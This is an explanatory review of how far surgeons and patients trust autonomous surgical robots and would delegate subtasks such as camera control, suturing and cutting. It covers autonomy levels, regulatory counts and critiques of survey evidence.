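# Surgeons' trust in autonomous surgical robots and their willingness to delegate parts of an operation

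## What surgeons could delegate, and what trust means here

Surgical robots hold and move instruments or a camera during an operation. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first robotic operation, a brain biopsy, to 1985 and cites figures showing that the robotic share of general surgery rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. In most of these operations the surgeon still makes every movement. Some newer robots perform a subtask, or bounded part of the operation, by themselves while a surgeon watches and can stop them, which is called supervised autonomy. How far it spreads depends on engineers and regulators, but also on which subtasks, if any, surgeons will delegate, and whether their willingness depends much on how well the robot performs.

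### A robot-assisted operation and its parts

To remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), for example, the surgeon makes a few cuts of 0.5 to 1.5 cm, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, and works with long instruments while watching video from a camera inside the body. Without a robot, assistants often hold the camera and pull tissue out of the way. In robotic surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console a little way from the patient, and three or four mechanical arms copy the surgeon's hand movements, which is called teleoperation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes how the robot also scales large hand movements down to small ones, filters out tremor and, on recent models, returns some sense of force.

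Five subtasks come up again and again in research on automation, and they differ a great deal in what can go wrong.

Camera control is the least risky task to delegate. The software has to find the instrument tips in the picture, follow the work, and determine when to move the camera and when to hold it still. A bad view seldom injures anyone directly, but an instrument that slips out of the picture can burn or puncture the bowel unnoticed. However, the surgeon sees a bad view at once and can stop working until it improves.

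Retraction means holding tissue aside or under tension so that the surgeon can see and cut. A robot must choose where to grip, estimate how far the tissue will stretch, and decide when the exposure is good enough, often with little or no measurement of force. Pulling too weakly leaves the surgeon cutting with a poor view, while pulling too hard can tear the liver or bowel. Yang and colleagues note that human surgeons who must judge force by eye already run the risk of tearing tissue.

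To suction blood, the robot has to recognise it, estimate where it is coming from, and bring the sucker tip close without grabbing a vessel or dislodging a clot that has sealed one. If the robot clears blood too slowly, the source of the bleeding stays hidden. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, call suction an attractive target for automation because bleeding often causes pauses and errors.

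Suturing is much harder. The robot must track the position and angle of a curved needle, choose where it enters and leaves the tissue, pass it from one gripper to the other, manage the thread, pull to the right tension, and recover if the needle slips. In a join between two ends of bowel, a loose or badly spaced stitch can let the contents leak into the abdomen, which can kill the patient. A stitch that is too tight can reduce blood flow to the tissue edge. Either mistake may look fine on the screen and become apparent only days later.

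To cut tissue, the robot must identify it and what lies behind it, keep it under tension, and choose a line to cut along. In gallbladder removal, the duct that the surgeon means to divide joins the main bile duct close by, and cutting the wrong one can leave a patient with lasting damage. A supervisor has little time to stop a cut, which can't be undone, whereas a slow retraction can be halted halfway.

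All five are harder in soft tissue than in bone. Bone keeps its shape, so a scan taken before the operation remains accurate during it. The liver and bowel deform, shift and vary from patient to patient, and the robot relies mainly on the camera image. Yang and colleagues therefore expect automation in the abdomen to begin with well-defined subtasks such as camera positioning and controlled retraction, and they think surgeons' confidence should be built there too. Their article is a perspective by surgeons and engineers, so its claims about trust are informed opinion rather than measured results.

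### Levels of autonomy

Researchers commonly grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. The examples for levels 4 and 5 below are hypothetical.

| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon makes every movement, with no robotic help | Keyhole gallbladder removal with hand-held instruments |
| 1 | The robot assists under the surgeon's continuous control | Teleoperation with the da Vinci system |
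| 2 | The robot carries out a specific task on instruction | The AquaBeam system removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a finished treatment map |
| 3 | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One plans a joint replacement and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4 | The robot plans and carries out a sequence with minimal human input | A robot decides how to join two ends of bowel, then sutures the whole join |
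| 5 | The robot does the entire operation alone | A robot removes a gallbladder with no surgeon involved |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of real devices at each level of autonomy. The researchers searched the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear such devices for sale, and identified 49 robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 from 37,981 records. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, 4 (8%) at level 2 and 3 (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5.

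The three level 3 machines mill bone, position a needle guide for prostate biopsy, and harvest hair follicles. Besides AquaBeam, the level 2 devices were a catheter robot, a hand-held tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, and Senhance, a keyhole system with automated camera control. Of the subtasks described above, these seven devices covered camera control and some kinds of cutting, but none was meant to retract an organ or sew up bowel. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3.

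The grades are less certain than they look from the percentages. Pescio and colleagues put most commercial systems at level 0, while the FDA review puts them at level 1. This difference is only about whether steadying and scaling the surgeon's own movements counts as assistance or as no autonomy. The disagreement is bigger at the higher levels. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine carries out the tissue-altering step as a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. The FDA review puts bone milling at level 3. Its grading is more useful for questions of delegation, since a surgeon who approves a plan and watches the cutter has delegated the movement but kept the decision.

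A robot's autonomy level is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Senhance's camera and AquaBeam's waterjet are both at level 2, but the camera only changes the view, while the waterjet removes tissue. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting separately what the robot can do, what the software can recommend, how far the work can run without human input, and who approves and overrides. Manufacturers' labels add to the confusion. In November 2026 the implant maker Zimmer Biomet introduced what it called a new category, "surgeon-guided autonomy" (Ortho Spine News, *Zimmer Biomet Introduces Surgeon-Guided Autonomy, a New Category in Intelligent Surgery*, 2026). A surgeon asked about "an autonomous robot" in a survey could be picturing almost any of these things.

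### What is in clinical use in 2026

In keyhole surgery, delegation has gone furthest with camera control. In September 2025 Ricardo Funke, chief of surgery at a clinic in Santiago, Chile, removed a patient's gallbladder without a human assistant while software steered the camera to follow his instruments. Fernandez, Cortes and Villegas (2025), in *AI-guided cameras make solo surgery possible in step towards surgical automation*, reported that Funke called the process "excellent", though this is one surgeon's opinion of one operation. A commercial product, ScoPilot, makes the camera on Moon Surgical's Maestro system follow an instrument tip that the surgeon selects. The trade site Surgical Robotics Technology reports that Maestro has been used on more than 1,100 patients, but this figure covers the whole system and doesn't show how often surgeons switched on the automatic camera. The FDA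 has since cleared a plan that lets the company keep changing the ScoPilot software, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*. Surgeons who have learned what the camera does well may therefore have to learn it again after an update.

Outside the abdomen, robots do more of the physical work. Besides the bone-milling and prostate systems, some dental robots prepare the bone or place an implant by themselves while a clinician supervises continuously, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

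Autonomous retraction, suction, suturing and cutting of soft tissue are still being researched. Robots have sutured bowel in live animals, and one carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight organs outside the body. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, points out that tests on such specimens involve no bleeding, movement of living tissue, or team reacting to complications. On da Vinci, the dominant system in hospitals, the surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments.

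Regulators are still working out what information to ask manufacturers for. In September 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted devices should submit, and Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices would follow on 2 and 3 December. One of the workshop's goals is to better understand user experience, according to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026).

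What anyone can know about surgeons' trust is limited because few surgeons have watched a robot sew a patient's tissue on its own. Most have to imagine the situation when they answer questions about it.

### Acceptance, trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose a surgeon is closing a join in the bowel and can let a robot place the next stitch while the surgeon watches with a finger on the stop button.

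Acceptance is a surgeon's stated willingness, in a survey or interview, to use an autonomous surgical robot, or a patient's stated willingness to undergo the operation. It can exist long before any robot is in the room. Trust is the attitude that this robot will place this stitch properly, when the outcome is uncertain and someone could be harmed. If the stitch leaks, the patient may suffer and the surgeon will have to answer for it. Reliance is behaviour, such as pressing the button and letting the robot sew.

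Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the robot is at a given task. Suppose the robot places 95 of 100 stitches correctly in clean tissue but only 80 of 100 when blood covers the edges (these numbers, and those that follow, are invented). A surgeon who expects 95 in both cases has calibrated trust in the first and too much in the second. A surgeon who expects 60 in both has too little trust throughout, and will do by hand much of the work the robot could have done. To stay calibrated, surgeons therefore have to adjust their trust as conditions change from one stitch to the next, rather than rely on a general opinion about robots.

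It's tempting to conclude that a surgeon should hand over the stitch only if the robot sews better. Under supervision that isn't quite right. Let *r* be the chance that the robot misplaces the stitch, *c* the chance that the surgeon catches and repairs such a mistake before it does harm, and *s* the chance that a stitch sewn by hand ends up harmfully wrong. If the harms are equally bad, handing over is safer when

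r × (1 − c) < s

If r is 5%, c is 90% and s is 1%, the robot's uncaught error rate is 0.5%, so delegating leads to fewer errors even though the robot makes more mistakes than the surgeon. If the surgeon pays less attention and c falls to 70%, the uncaught error rate rises to 1.5%, and delegating becomes worse than operating by hand. This is a problem for supervised autonomy because a surgeon who trusts the robot more may watch it less, and the watching was part of what made the trust reasonable. Cutting is also harder to delegate than camera control because the surgeon has hardly any time to catch a mistake. That puts c close to zero, so the robot has to be about as good as the surgeon on its own.

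### Three ways to measure it, and why they disagree

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Before or after the stitch, the surgeon rates a statement such as "I am confident that the robot will place the next stitch correctly" from 1 to 7. The rating measures trust if the surgeon has a particular robot and task in mind. A similar question measures something closer to acceptance when the person answering has never seen the robot work.

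Another method is to let the surgeon choose between manual and automatic mode before every stitch and record how often they pick automatic. This measures reliance, which depends on more than trust. A surgeon who rates their trust in the robot at 3 out of 7 may still choose automatic mode at the end of a six-hour operation because they are tired of sewing by hand. Another who rates it at 6 may sew by hand to show a trainee how it is done. In bench tests, surgeons may also choose automatic mode because there is little risk in trying it on a plastic pad.

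The last method is to count interventions, meaning any human act that corrects, pauses or replaces what the robot is doing. A takeover is an intervention in which the human resumes full control. Researchers can count interventions in real operations without interrupting anyone, but a total alone is easy to misread. Suppose the robot places 100 stitches, 10 of them bad, and two surgeons each intervene 12 times. The first stops nine bad stitches and three good ones, missing one error. The second stops four bad stitches and eight good ones, missing six errors. Their totals are the same, but only the first surgeon can reliably tell when the robot is failing. To assess calibration, a study has to record whether each intervention was necessary and which errors the surgeon missed.

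A low count of stops is just as hard to interpret. The robot may have sewn well, the surgeon may have stopped paying attention, or the stop button may have worked too slowly to be worth pressing. If a trial's rules require the surgeon to pause the robot whenever in doubt, a high count may reflect those rules more than the surgeon's level of trust.

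## Surveys of surgeons and surgical teams

Most of the figures on what surgeons would hand over to a robot come from surveys, which measure acceptance rather than reliance. Most of these surveys cover artificial intelligence (AI) in surgery generally and include at most one or two questions about a robot that operates by itself.

### A robot arm that places spinal screws

In *Attitudes of the Surgical Team Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, Layard Horsfall, Palmisciano and colleagues (2021) asked the most concrete question about autonomy. They had already surveyed neurosurgical patients in a similar way, and they carried out this study in two stages. First, in June 2020, they put four open questions to staff at one academic neurosurgical unit. Of the 33 people who replied, 14 were surgeons and 10 were anaesthetists. About half (17) mentioned surgical assistance or automation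 as a role for AI. Eleven named unreliable software or data as a disadvantage, and 5 worried that staff would rely on AI too much.

The researchers turned these answers into six short scenarios, which they circulated in September 2020 on Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn, and by email to members of neurosurgical societies. One hundred people in 25 countries responded, 70 of them in the UK. The respondents included 60 surgeons, 18 anaesthetists and 11 nurses, as well as operating room practitioners and device representatives.

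In the autonomy scenario, a robotic arm inserts screws and rods by itself during complex spine surgery, guided by an AI system. The system plans each screw's path from preoperative scans and chooses the screw's length and material. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with this use of AI and how comfortable they would feel as part of the surgical team. Of the 100 respondents, 66 agreed somewhat or strongly, and 58 said they would be comfortable.

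It makes sense that fewer people said they were comfortable with the use of AI than agreed with it. People can agree with it as a general policy for other hospitals and other people's patients. To answer the comfort question, they have to imagine being at the operation themselves, where a misplaced screw can injure the spinal cord and someone has to explain the injury to the patient.

However, the 8-point gap is weak evidence about autonomy in particular. The gap was 6 points (85% agreed and 79% were comfortable) in a scenario where software labels the anatomy and warns the surgeon of hazards but moves nothing. For automated follow-up after discharge, the gap was slightly reversed, with 49% agreeing and 52% comfortable. The researchers didn't test whether any of these gaps was larger than chance would produce, and with 100 respondents, a difference of a few points means very little.

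The differences between scenarios are more informative. Among the same respondents, the share who were comfortable with the screw-placing arm was 21 percentage points lower than the share who were comfortable with hazard alerts. A surgeon who gets an alert still decides what to do and moves the instruments, whereas the arm takes over the movement and much of the plan.

Physical danger doesn't explain the whole ranking. The follow-up system came last, even though it only phones patients, asks about their recovery and books appointments. An AI system that reads a brain scan and orders further scans also got slightly less support (62%) than the robot. The wording may be one reason, since the robot scenario describes the arm as supporting the surgeon, while the follow-up scenario doesn't mention a clinician. But 70% agreed with a system that plans a patient's route to surgery and reorders the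 operating list, and that scenario hardly mentions a clinician either.

A bigger problem is that all these percentages are for the whole team. An anaesthetist who feels comfortable next to the robot isn't delegating anything to it. The share of the 60 surgeons who agreed with using the screw-placing arm could be anywhere from 43% (26 surgeons), if all 40 non-surgeons agreed, to 100%, if the 34 people who didn't agree were all non-surgeons. For comfort, the range is 30% to 97%. The true figures are probably well inside these ranges, but the published percentages don't establish that most surgeons would be comfortable.

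### Surgeons as the robot's patients

Voskens, Abbing and colleagues (2022), in *A nationwide survey on the perceptions of general surgeons on artificial intelligence*, surveyed members of the Dutch Association for Surgery by email in March 2021. Responses came from 222 surgeons and 91 surgical residents, who together made up 17% of the membership. Only 22% of respondents said they would undergo gallbladder surgery performed by "a future fully autonomous robot controlled by AI".

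Full autonomy is one of several possible reasons for the drop from 66% to 22%. The Dutch question is about soft tissue rather than bone, involves no surgeon and has respondents imagine themselves as the patient. It also allows only yes or no, which, if anything, should have raised the share of favourable answers, because undecided respondents had to choose one.

Some 85% of the Dutch respondents thought AI could be of value in surgery, and only 7% worried that it would take their job. But 47% were concerned about losing autonomy, and 83% thought the surgeon should be liable for a complication that arose while using an AI guidance tool. A surgeon using such a tool still holds the instruments. If surgeons also expect to be blamed for a robot's stitches, they have a reason to refuse to delegate suturing even if the robot does it well.

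*Perceptions of Surgeons in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq* (Hawezy, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey of 246 specialists and 70 residents recruited through social media. Asked a similar question, only 47 of the 316 (15%) agreed that a fully autonomous robot should perform gallbladder surgery in the future. Hawezy describes this as nearly the same as the Dutch result, but the two figures aren't really comparable because his survey let people answer "neutral", while the Dutch question made them choose. On a related item about robotic surgery for themselves or close relatives, 53% of his respondents answered "neutral", 21% agreed and 26% disagreed.

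There is little evidence on how views have changed. *Surgeons' Awareness, Expectations, and Involvement with Artificial Intelligence* (Arboit, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on similar international surveys run in 2021 and 2024, based on answers from 496 and 148 respondents. About a fifth were trainees or medical students, and most of the rest were senior surgeons. Across both surveys, about 97% were willing to use AI in their practice, but average interest in surgical automation fell from 3.75 to 3.35 on a scale of 1 to 6. Interest in AI that improves the surgeon's view rose from 4.92 to 5.19, and interest in AI for administration rose from 3.98 to 4.61.

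The fall itself is less certain. The two groups were different people, and the researchers reached many of the first group through the mailing list for a webinar on AI and many of the second through a surgical congress's phone app. They also compared many items, so a single p-value of 0.021 is weak evidence.

### Few questions about individual subtasks

No survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to have asked surgeons which of camera control, retraction, suturing and cutting they would hand over, though one may well exist in a specialist journal. The closest is a German survey of about 200 surgeons and residents, *Technological advancements in surgical laparoscopy considering artificial intelligence* (2023), which asked what an AI-based assistant for keyhole surgery should do. Better camera positioning appealed to 71%, a system that protects tissue from damage to 59%, and a warning of tissue damage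 to 57%.

These answers are wishes, and a surgeon can want a better-placed camera without wanting software to place it. The most popular item, at 81%, was simple and intuitive handling, which an easier joystick would satisfy. The figures for tissue may be better evidence of willingness to delegate, but the question doesn't make clear whether "protection" meant that the system would hold an instrument back. If respondents read it that way, about as many wanted a machine that intervenes as wanted one that only warns.

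In *Clinical Desire for an Artificial Intelligence–Based Surgical Assistant System*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) surveyed surgeons about an assistant that would let one surgeon do a keyhole operation alone. Funke did something close to this in Santiago in 2025, but we can't infer from surgeons' desire for such an assistant which of its tasks they would leave unsupervised.

More recent surveys in general surgery have focused on guidance. Chen, Wang and Sarin (2025), in *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, surveyed the robotics committee of an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. Of the 55 surgeons who replied, 20 (36%) chose AI-assisted navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they most wanted. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, asked 53 surgeons to rate five forms of AI assistance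 during operations, all of them kinds of guidance, which leaves the cutting to the surgeon.

*Orthopaedic surgeons display a positive outlook towards artificial intelligence* (Rupp, Moser and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 360 orthopaedic surgeons and residents in the German-speaking countries. None of the four uses of AI in the survey involved a robot, but the answers suggest where respondents would limit AI's role. While 76% were open to AI that analyses X-rays and other images before a specialist makes the diagnosis, only 41% were open to AI that suggests a treatment, even though a specialist would still make the final decision.

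Rupp and colleagues also asked how competent AI would have to be, and respondents disagreed. About 15% would accept the level of a resident, while 28% wanted that of a recognised expert. A single question like this isn't enough for a supervised robot, because the competence it needs also depends on how many of its mistakes the surgeon can catch.

Spine surgeons have more experience with robots that help with bone. In *Current state and future perspectives of spinal navigation and robotics* (2024), 70% of respondents wanted robots to cover more of the operation, such as removing a disc, and 63% expected precise, self-controlled positioning of the patient or operating table. These answers don't show who would control the robot during the extra steps. As reasons for not having a spinal robot, 77% cited the purchase price and 28% cited too little benefit. Price therefore keeps many hospitals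 from buying a robot, whether or not their surgeons would trust it.

There is even less evidence elsewhere. Hawezy found that 6 of 18 urologists favoured surgery with AI tools such as robots, compared with 39 of 172 general surgeons, but with so few urologists the difference could easily be due to chance. Gulia, Hosthor and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption Readiness of AI-Based Robotic Surgery in Head and Neck Disciplines*, surveyed 150 surgeons from an Indian dental college in late 2023. Average willingness to adopt robotic surgery ranged from 4.06 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the specialty. These high scores may not reflect support for autonomy, because the item mentioned only "robotic surgery", and a surgeon who wants to buy a teleoperated robot could agree with it completely.

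The table gives the survey wording behind the main figures. Where it gives no response rate, the researchers either didn't report one or had no reliable count of how many people received the survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layard Horsfall and colleagues | 100 members of surgical teams, 60 of them surgeons | None | Agreement with an AI-guided arm that inserts spinal screws and rods, and comfort on the team | 66% agreed, 58% comfortable |
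| Voskens and colleagues | 222 surgeons, 91 residents | 17% | Willingness to have gallbladder surgery by a fully autonomous robot | 22% yes |
| Hawezy | 246 specialists, 70 residents | None | Agreement that a fully autonomous robot should do gallbladder surgery | 15% agreed |
| Arboit and colleagues | 496 surgeons, trainees and students in 2021, 148 in 2024 | None | Interest in surgical automation, from 1 to 6 | Average 3.75, then 3.35 |
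| Chen and colleagues | 55 surgeons on a robotics committee | 60% | Most wanted new robotic function | 36% chose AI navigation or guidance |
| Rupp and colleagues | 360 orthopaedic surgeons and residents | 9% | Level of competence that AI must reach | 28% said a recognised expert's |
| Gulia and colleagues | 150 head and neck surgeons, including trainees | None | Willingness to adopt robotic surgery, from 1 to 5 | Average 4.06 to 4.40 by specialty |

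### What experts expect robots to do first

Expert opinion partly fills the gap on individual subtasks. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) summarises discussions among surgeons, engineers, company staff and officials from US funding agencies, who met in Indianapolis in December 2025. The group on surgical robots thought camera control, suturing along a predefined path, bone cutting and needle placement were suitable for autonomy in the short term. For the long term, it listed soft tissue dissection, control of bleeding, complex joins between organs or vessels, and decisions that change as the operation unfolds.

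Suturing appears on both sides of this list, depending on whether someone has already marked the path, and so does cutting, depending on whether the tissue is bone. A survey would naturally treat each subtask as a single item, but a surgeon could reasonably accept a robot that closes a straight skin wound and refuse one that joins two ends of bowel. The question "Would you let a robot suture?" wouldn't capture that difference. The list omits retraction, although Yang and colleagues expected controlled retraction to be among the first subtasks that robots automate in the abdomen.

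The workshop's ranking is mostly about what is technically feasible, not what surgeons would allow. Each group had 30 minutes for its questions, and the report gives no vote for or against any subtask. More than half of the listed participants came from Purdue University, where Wachs is an industrial engineer, so the ranking probably reflects engineers' judgement at least as much as surgeons'. The report also argues for a new national research centre in the field, which is a reason for caution about its short-term optimism.

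*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (2026) identifies removing polyps from the womb and tubal ligation (closing the fallopian tubes) as candidates for autonomous surgical robots, because both follow fairly standard steps in a confined space. It adds that researchers have paid little attention to what health professionals in gynaecology think of such robots.

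In the eye surgery section of their perspective, Yang and colleagues argue that many of the benefits of full automation disappear if a surgeon has to advance the robot from each step to the next, which is a problem for delegating one subtask at a time. They propose teaching the robot separate steps first and then linking them, with at least 1,000 training cases and a stop function. The robot itself, or a trained physician assistant or nurse, could watch for the need to stop, so that each patient wouldn't need a separate surgeon. The surgeon would then hand over the supervision as well as the movement. None of the surveys in the table covers handing over supervision, and a surgeon who would let a robot make an incision while they watched might well refuse to let a nurse watch it instead.

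### Who answered, and what they were picturing

Recruitment is an obvious weakness of these surveys. When researchers post a link on social media, they can't know how many surgeons saw it and ignored it. Emailing a society's members gives a known response rate, but rates of 17% and 9% leave plenty of room for bias. Voskens and colleagues suspect that surgeons interested in AI were more likely to reply, so even 22% may be too high. Chen and colleagues got a 60% response rate, but only by surveying people who already sat on a robotics committee.

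Many samples lean towards academic surgeons, and it's hard to say how far this skews the results. In Hawezy's survey, academics were much more hopeful about AI. Only 24% of them said it would never or rarely improve operations, compared with 56% of non-academics. But in the Dutch survey, surgeons in academic and district hospitals scored the same on their expectations of AI (3.6 out of 5), although the academics believed they knew more about it.

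Using one scenario, the placement of spinal screws, to represent all autonomous surgery probably makes surgeons look more willing than they are. Spinal screws go into bone along a path that the system can plan from a scan, and the Indianapolis workshop expected robots to take on this sort of task early. Agreement might have been much lower for a robot that dissects around a bile duct. Only 11 of the 37 consultant neurosurgeons in the survey by Layard Horsfall and colleagues gave spine surgery as a subspecialty, so most were judging a robot for an operation outside their main field.

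The scenario is also vague about who remains in charge. On the scale that Lee and colleagues use, the arm is at level 3 if a surgeon approves its plan and watches it, and closer to level 4 if nobody does. Respondents had to decide for themselves which applied, so the 66% may include both people who pictured a surgeon ready to stop the arm and people who did not.

Respondents' inexperience adds to these problems. In the Dutch survey, 83% had never used AI clinically. In Gulia and colleagues' survey, only 31 of 150 surgeons (21%) often took part in robotic operations of any kind. Those with more exposure to robots viewed them more favourably (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but this may only be because surgeons who like robots seek them out, so it doesn't show that using one would change a sceptic's mind.

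The main questions about autonomy also leave out how often the robot fails. Suppose two surgeons would both accept a robot that misplaces 1 screw in 1,000 and refuse one that misplaces 1 in 20 (invented numbers). If one imagines the better robot and the other imagines the worse one, they will give opposite answers even though they have the same standards. A more useful survey would specify the subtask, who is watching, and how quickly they can stop the robot, then vary the error rate to find the rate at which surgeons change their minds.

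## Surveys of patients and the public

Even if a surgeon is willing to let a robot suture, the patient must also agree. Patients have more to lose than surgeons if the robot errs, and they can't watch or stop it while under anaesthetic. Many also don't know what surgical robots do today, so their survey answers are harder to interpret than surgeons'.

### What patients would let the robot control

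*Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures. The researchers interviewed 50 surgical patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between April and July 2025. A robot had assisted in 23 of their operations. The interviewers described today's robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, including some of their benefits, and then asked open and closed questions.

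In the closed questions, 28 of the 50 patients (56%) were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. This is a fairly strict measure, because the researchers counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness. But with so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval (about 42% to 69%) is too wide to establish that most patients would agree.

Willingness depended on what the robot would control. Wu and colleagues asked about planning, decisions during surgery, instruments, taking account of the patient's preferences, changes of plan such as halting the operation, and decisions that could leave the patient disabled. If the robot controlled the instruments, 43% were highly willing. If it controlled decisions that could cause a disability, only 14% were. (The paper's abstract gives 46% for instruments. No whole number of people out of 50 makes 43%, so a few patients may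 have skipped the question, and the two figures differ by only two or three people.)

Patients are therefore more willing to delegate movements than serious decisions. Rupp and colleagues found a similar preference among orthopaedic surgeons, who were much more open to AI that analyses images than to AI that suggests a treatment. During an operation, though, movements and decisions are hard to separate. A robot that cuts near the bile duct controls an instrument and also makes a choice that could disable the patient, so it's unclear whether the 43% or the 14% applies. The answers also don't show which subtasks patients would most readily delegate, because "instruments" covers everything from holding the camera to cutting.

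Oddly, more patients were willing to have "semi-autonomous surgery" in general (56%) than when the robot controlled the instruments (43%). Some of those who agreed to the general description probably pictured a robot that does little.

Patients also rated, on separate scales, how much control they wanted the surgeon and the robot to have. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control, meaning more than an equal share, over all six parts. But 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments, and 32% wanted it to have a high level of control over taking patients' preferences into account. Taken literally, these answers mean that many patients wanted both the surgeon and the robot to have the larger share. They may have meant that the robot should move the instruments while the surgeon keeps the power to overrule it, which is close to supervised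 autonomy. However, the scales didn't make patients divide control between the two, so some may simply have rated both highly.

Wu and colleagues also asked patients which of 18 kinds of information they would need before consenting. All but one patient (98%) wanted to know how the robot would be used in the operation, 88% wanted to know the risk of unexpected complications, and 86% wanted to know the team's experience with robots. Fewer wanted evidence that such robots work (78%) or wanted to know the robot's level of autonomy (74%).

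The researchers contacted 572 patients and only 50 took part, so the sample probably leans towards people who are interested in robots. They found no link between willingness and age, sex or any other characteristic, but with so few participants they would have detected only large differences.

### Partial and full autonomy

Palmisciano, Jamjoom and colleagues (2020) asked about partly and fully autonomous surgery separately in *Attitudes of patients and their relatives toward artificial intelligence in neurosurgery*. They collected themes from 20 former patients, used them to write short cases, and presented these to 107 neurosurgical inpatients and relatives over two weeks. Of these respondents, 58% considered partly autonomous surgery appropriate and 48% considered it acceptable. For fully autonomous surgery, the figures were 27% and 18%. Because the same people judged both, the drop of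 about 30 points is good evidence that they objected to removing the surgeon, not just to AI in the operating room. Most (82%) thought it appropriate for AI to warn of complications in real time.

Layard Horsfall and colleagues later put similar but not identical cases to surgical teams. Among staff, 66% agreed with using the screw-placing arm and 58% would be comfortable working beside it. These figures are 8 to 10 points higher than the patients' figures for partly autonomous surgery, and about 40 points higher than those for fully autonomous surgery. Patients and relatives were probably more cautious than staff, but we can't tell by how much because it is unclear which type of surgery is the closer match for the arm.

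A better comparison may be with surgeons who imagine themselves as the patient. Voskens and colleagues found that 22% of Dutch surgeons and residents would let a fully autonomous robot remove their own gallbladder, close to the 18% of neurosurgical patients and relatives who found full autonomy acceptable. The operations are very different, so the similarity could be a coincidence. It could also mean that people become cautious when they imagine having surgery, whatever their profession.

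Jain and Fosch-Villaronga got a much more favourable result in *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*. Of the 750 Europeans they surveyed through the online platform Prolific, 63% said they were comfortable with fully autonomous surgical robots, but this includes 196 people who were only "slightly comfortable". Without them, the figure drops to 37%. Only 41 people (5%) were "extremely comfortable". Wu and colleagues' 56% would also have been higher if they had counted patients who were "somewhat willing".

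When Jain and Fosch-Villaronga asked about medical supervision, 88% were in favour, compared with 63% for the earlier question. The 25-point difference may not accurately measure the effect of adding a supervisor. The earlier question covered both an absent surgeon and one who only supervised, so some of the 63% may already have been picturing a supervisor.

Patients may also care where the surgeon is. Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, surveyed 216 UK adults in 2021 about teleoperation rather than autonomy. Only 43% were comfortable with a surgeon in another room, 24% with one in another hospital, and 18% with one in another country. Patients as well as surgeons might therefore resist Yang and colleagues' proposal that a nurse or the robot itself could watch for the need to stop.

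The public's views on blame give surgeons a further reason for caution. In Jain and Fosch-Villaronga's survey, 67% of respondents wanted doctors and hospitals to stay liable for harm during autonomous surgery, as they are now, and 89% wanted manufacturers to answer for technical faults. When a robot misplaces a stitch, it may be hard to tell whether the software or the supervision was at fault, so a surgeon can't count on the manufacturer taking the blame.

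### Why people prefer less autonomy

Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, tried to explain these preferences. In October 2020 they surveyed 1,221 US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Respondents rated three grades of technology:

- A "surgical extender" moves only under the surgeon's control.
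- A "semiautonomous" robot gives the surgeon guidance but takes no independent action.
- An "autonomous" robot performs tasks without direct interaction with the surgeon.

Respondents preferred both of the first two options to the autonomous robot. But the survey's "semiautonomous" robot does less by itself than the one Wu and colleagues described, which can act without direct surgeon control. The survey therefore had no category for a robot that sews while a surgeon watches, and respondents' preference for "semiautonomous" surgery doesn't show that they support supervised autonomy.

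To find out what lay behind people's attitudes, the researchers built a structural equation model. Such a model estimates a few underlying opinions from groups of survey items, then calculates how strongly each opinion predicts the overall attitude. With all scores standardised, and higher scores meaning a more favourable view, the result was roughly

attitude = 0.71 × time + 0.61 × safety + 0.53 × reliability − 0.33 × usefulness − 0.01 × social approval

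"Time" means the expected loss of time and inconvenience to the patient. The last two terms weren't statistically significant, and the model accounted for 62% of the variation in attitudes.

Shen and colleagues conclude that concerns about safety, reliability and efficiency drive the differences in attitude. This is plausible, but they measured safety and reliability poorly. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer items meant to capture the same opinion, was 0.22 for safety and 0.26 for reliability, and they treat anything below 0.5 as low. Time had an acceptable alpha of 0.75 and the largest coefficient in the model, yet they write in the abstract that it had no significant impact.

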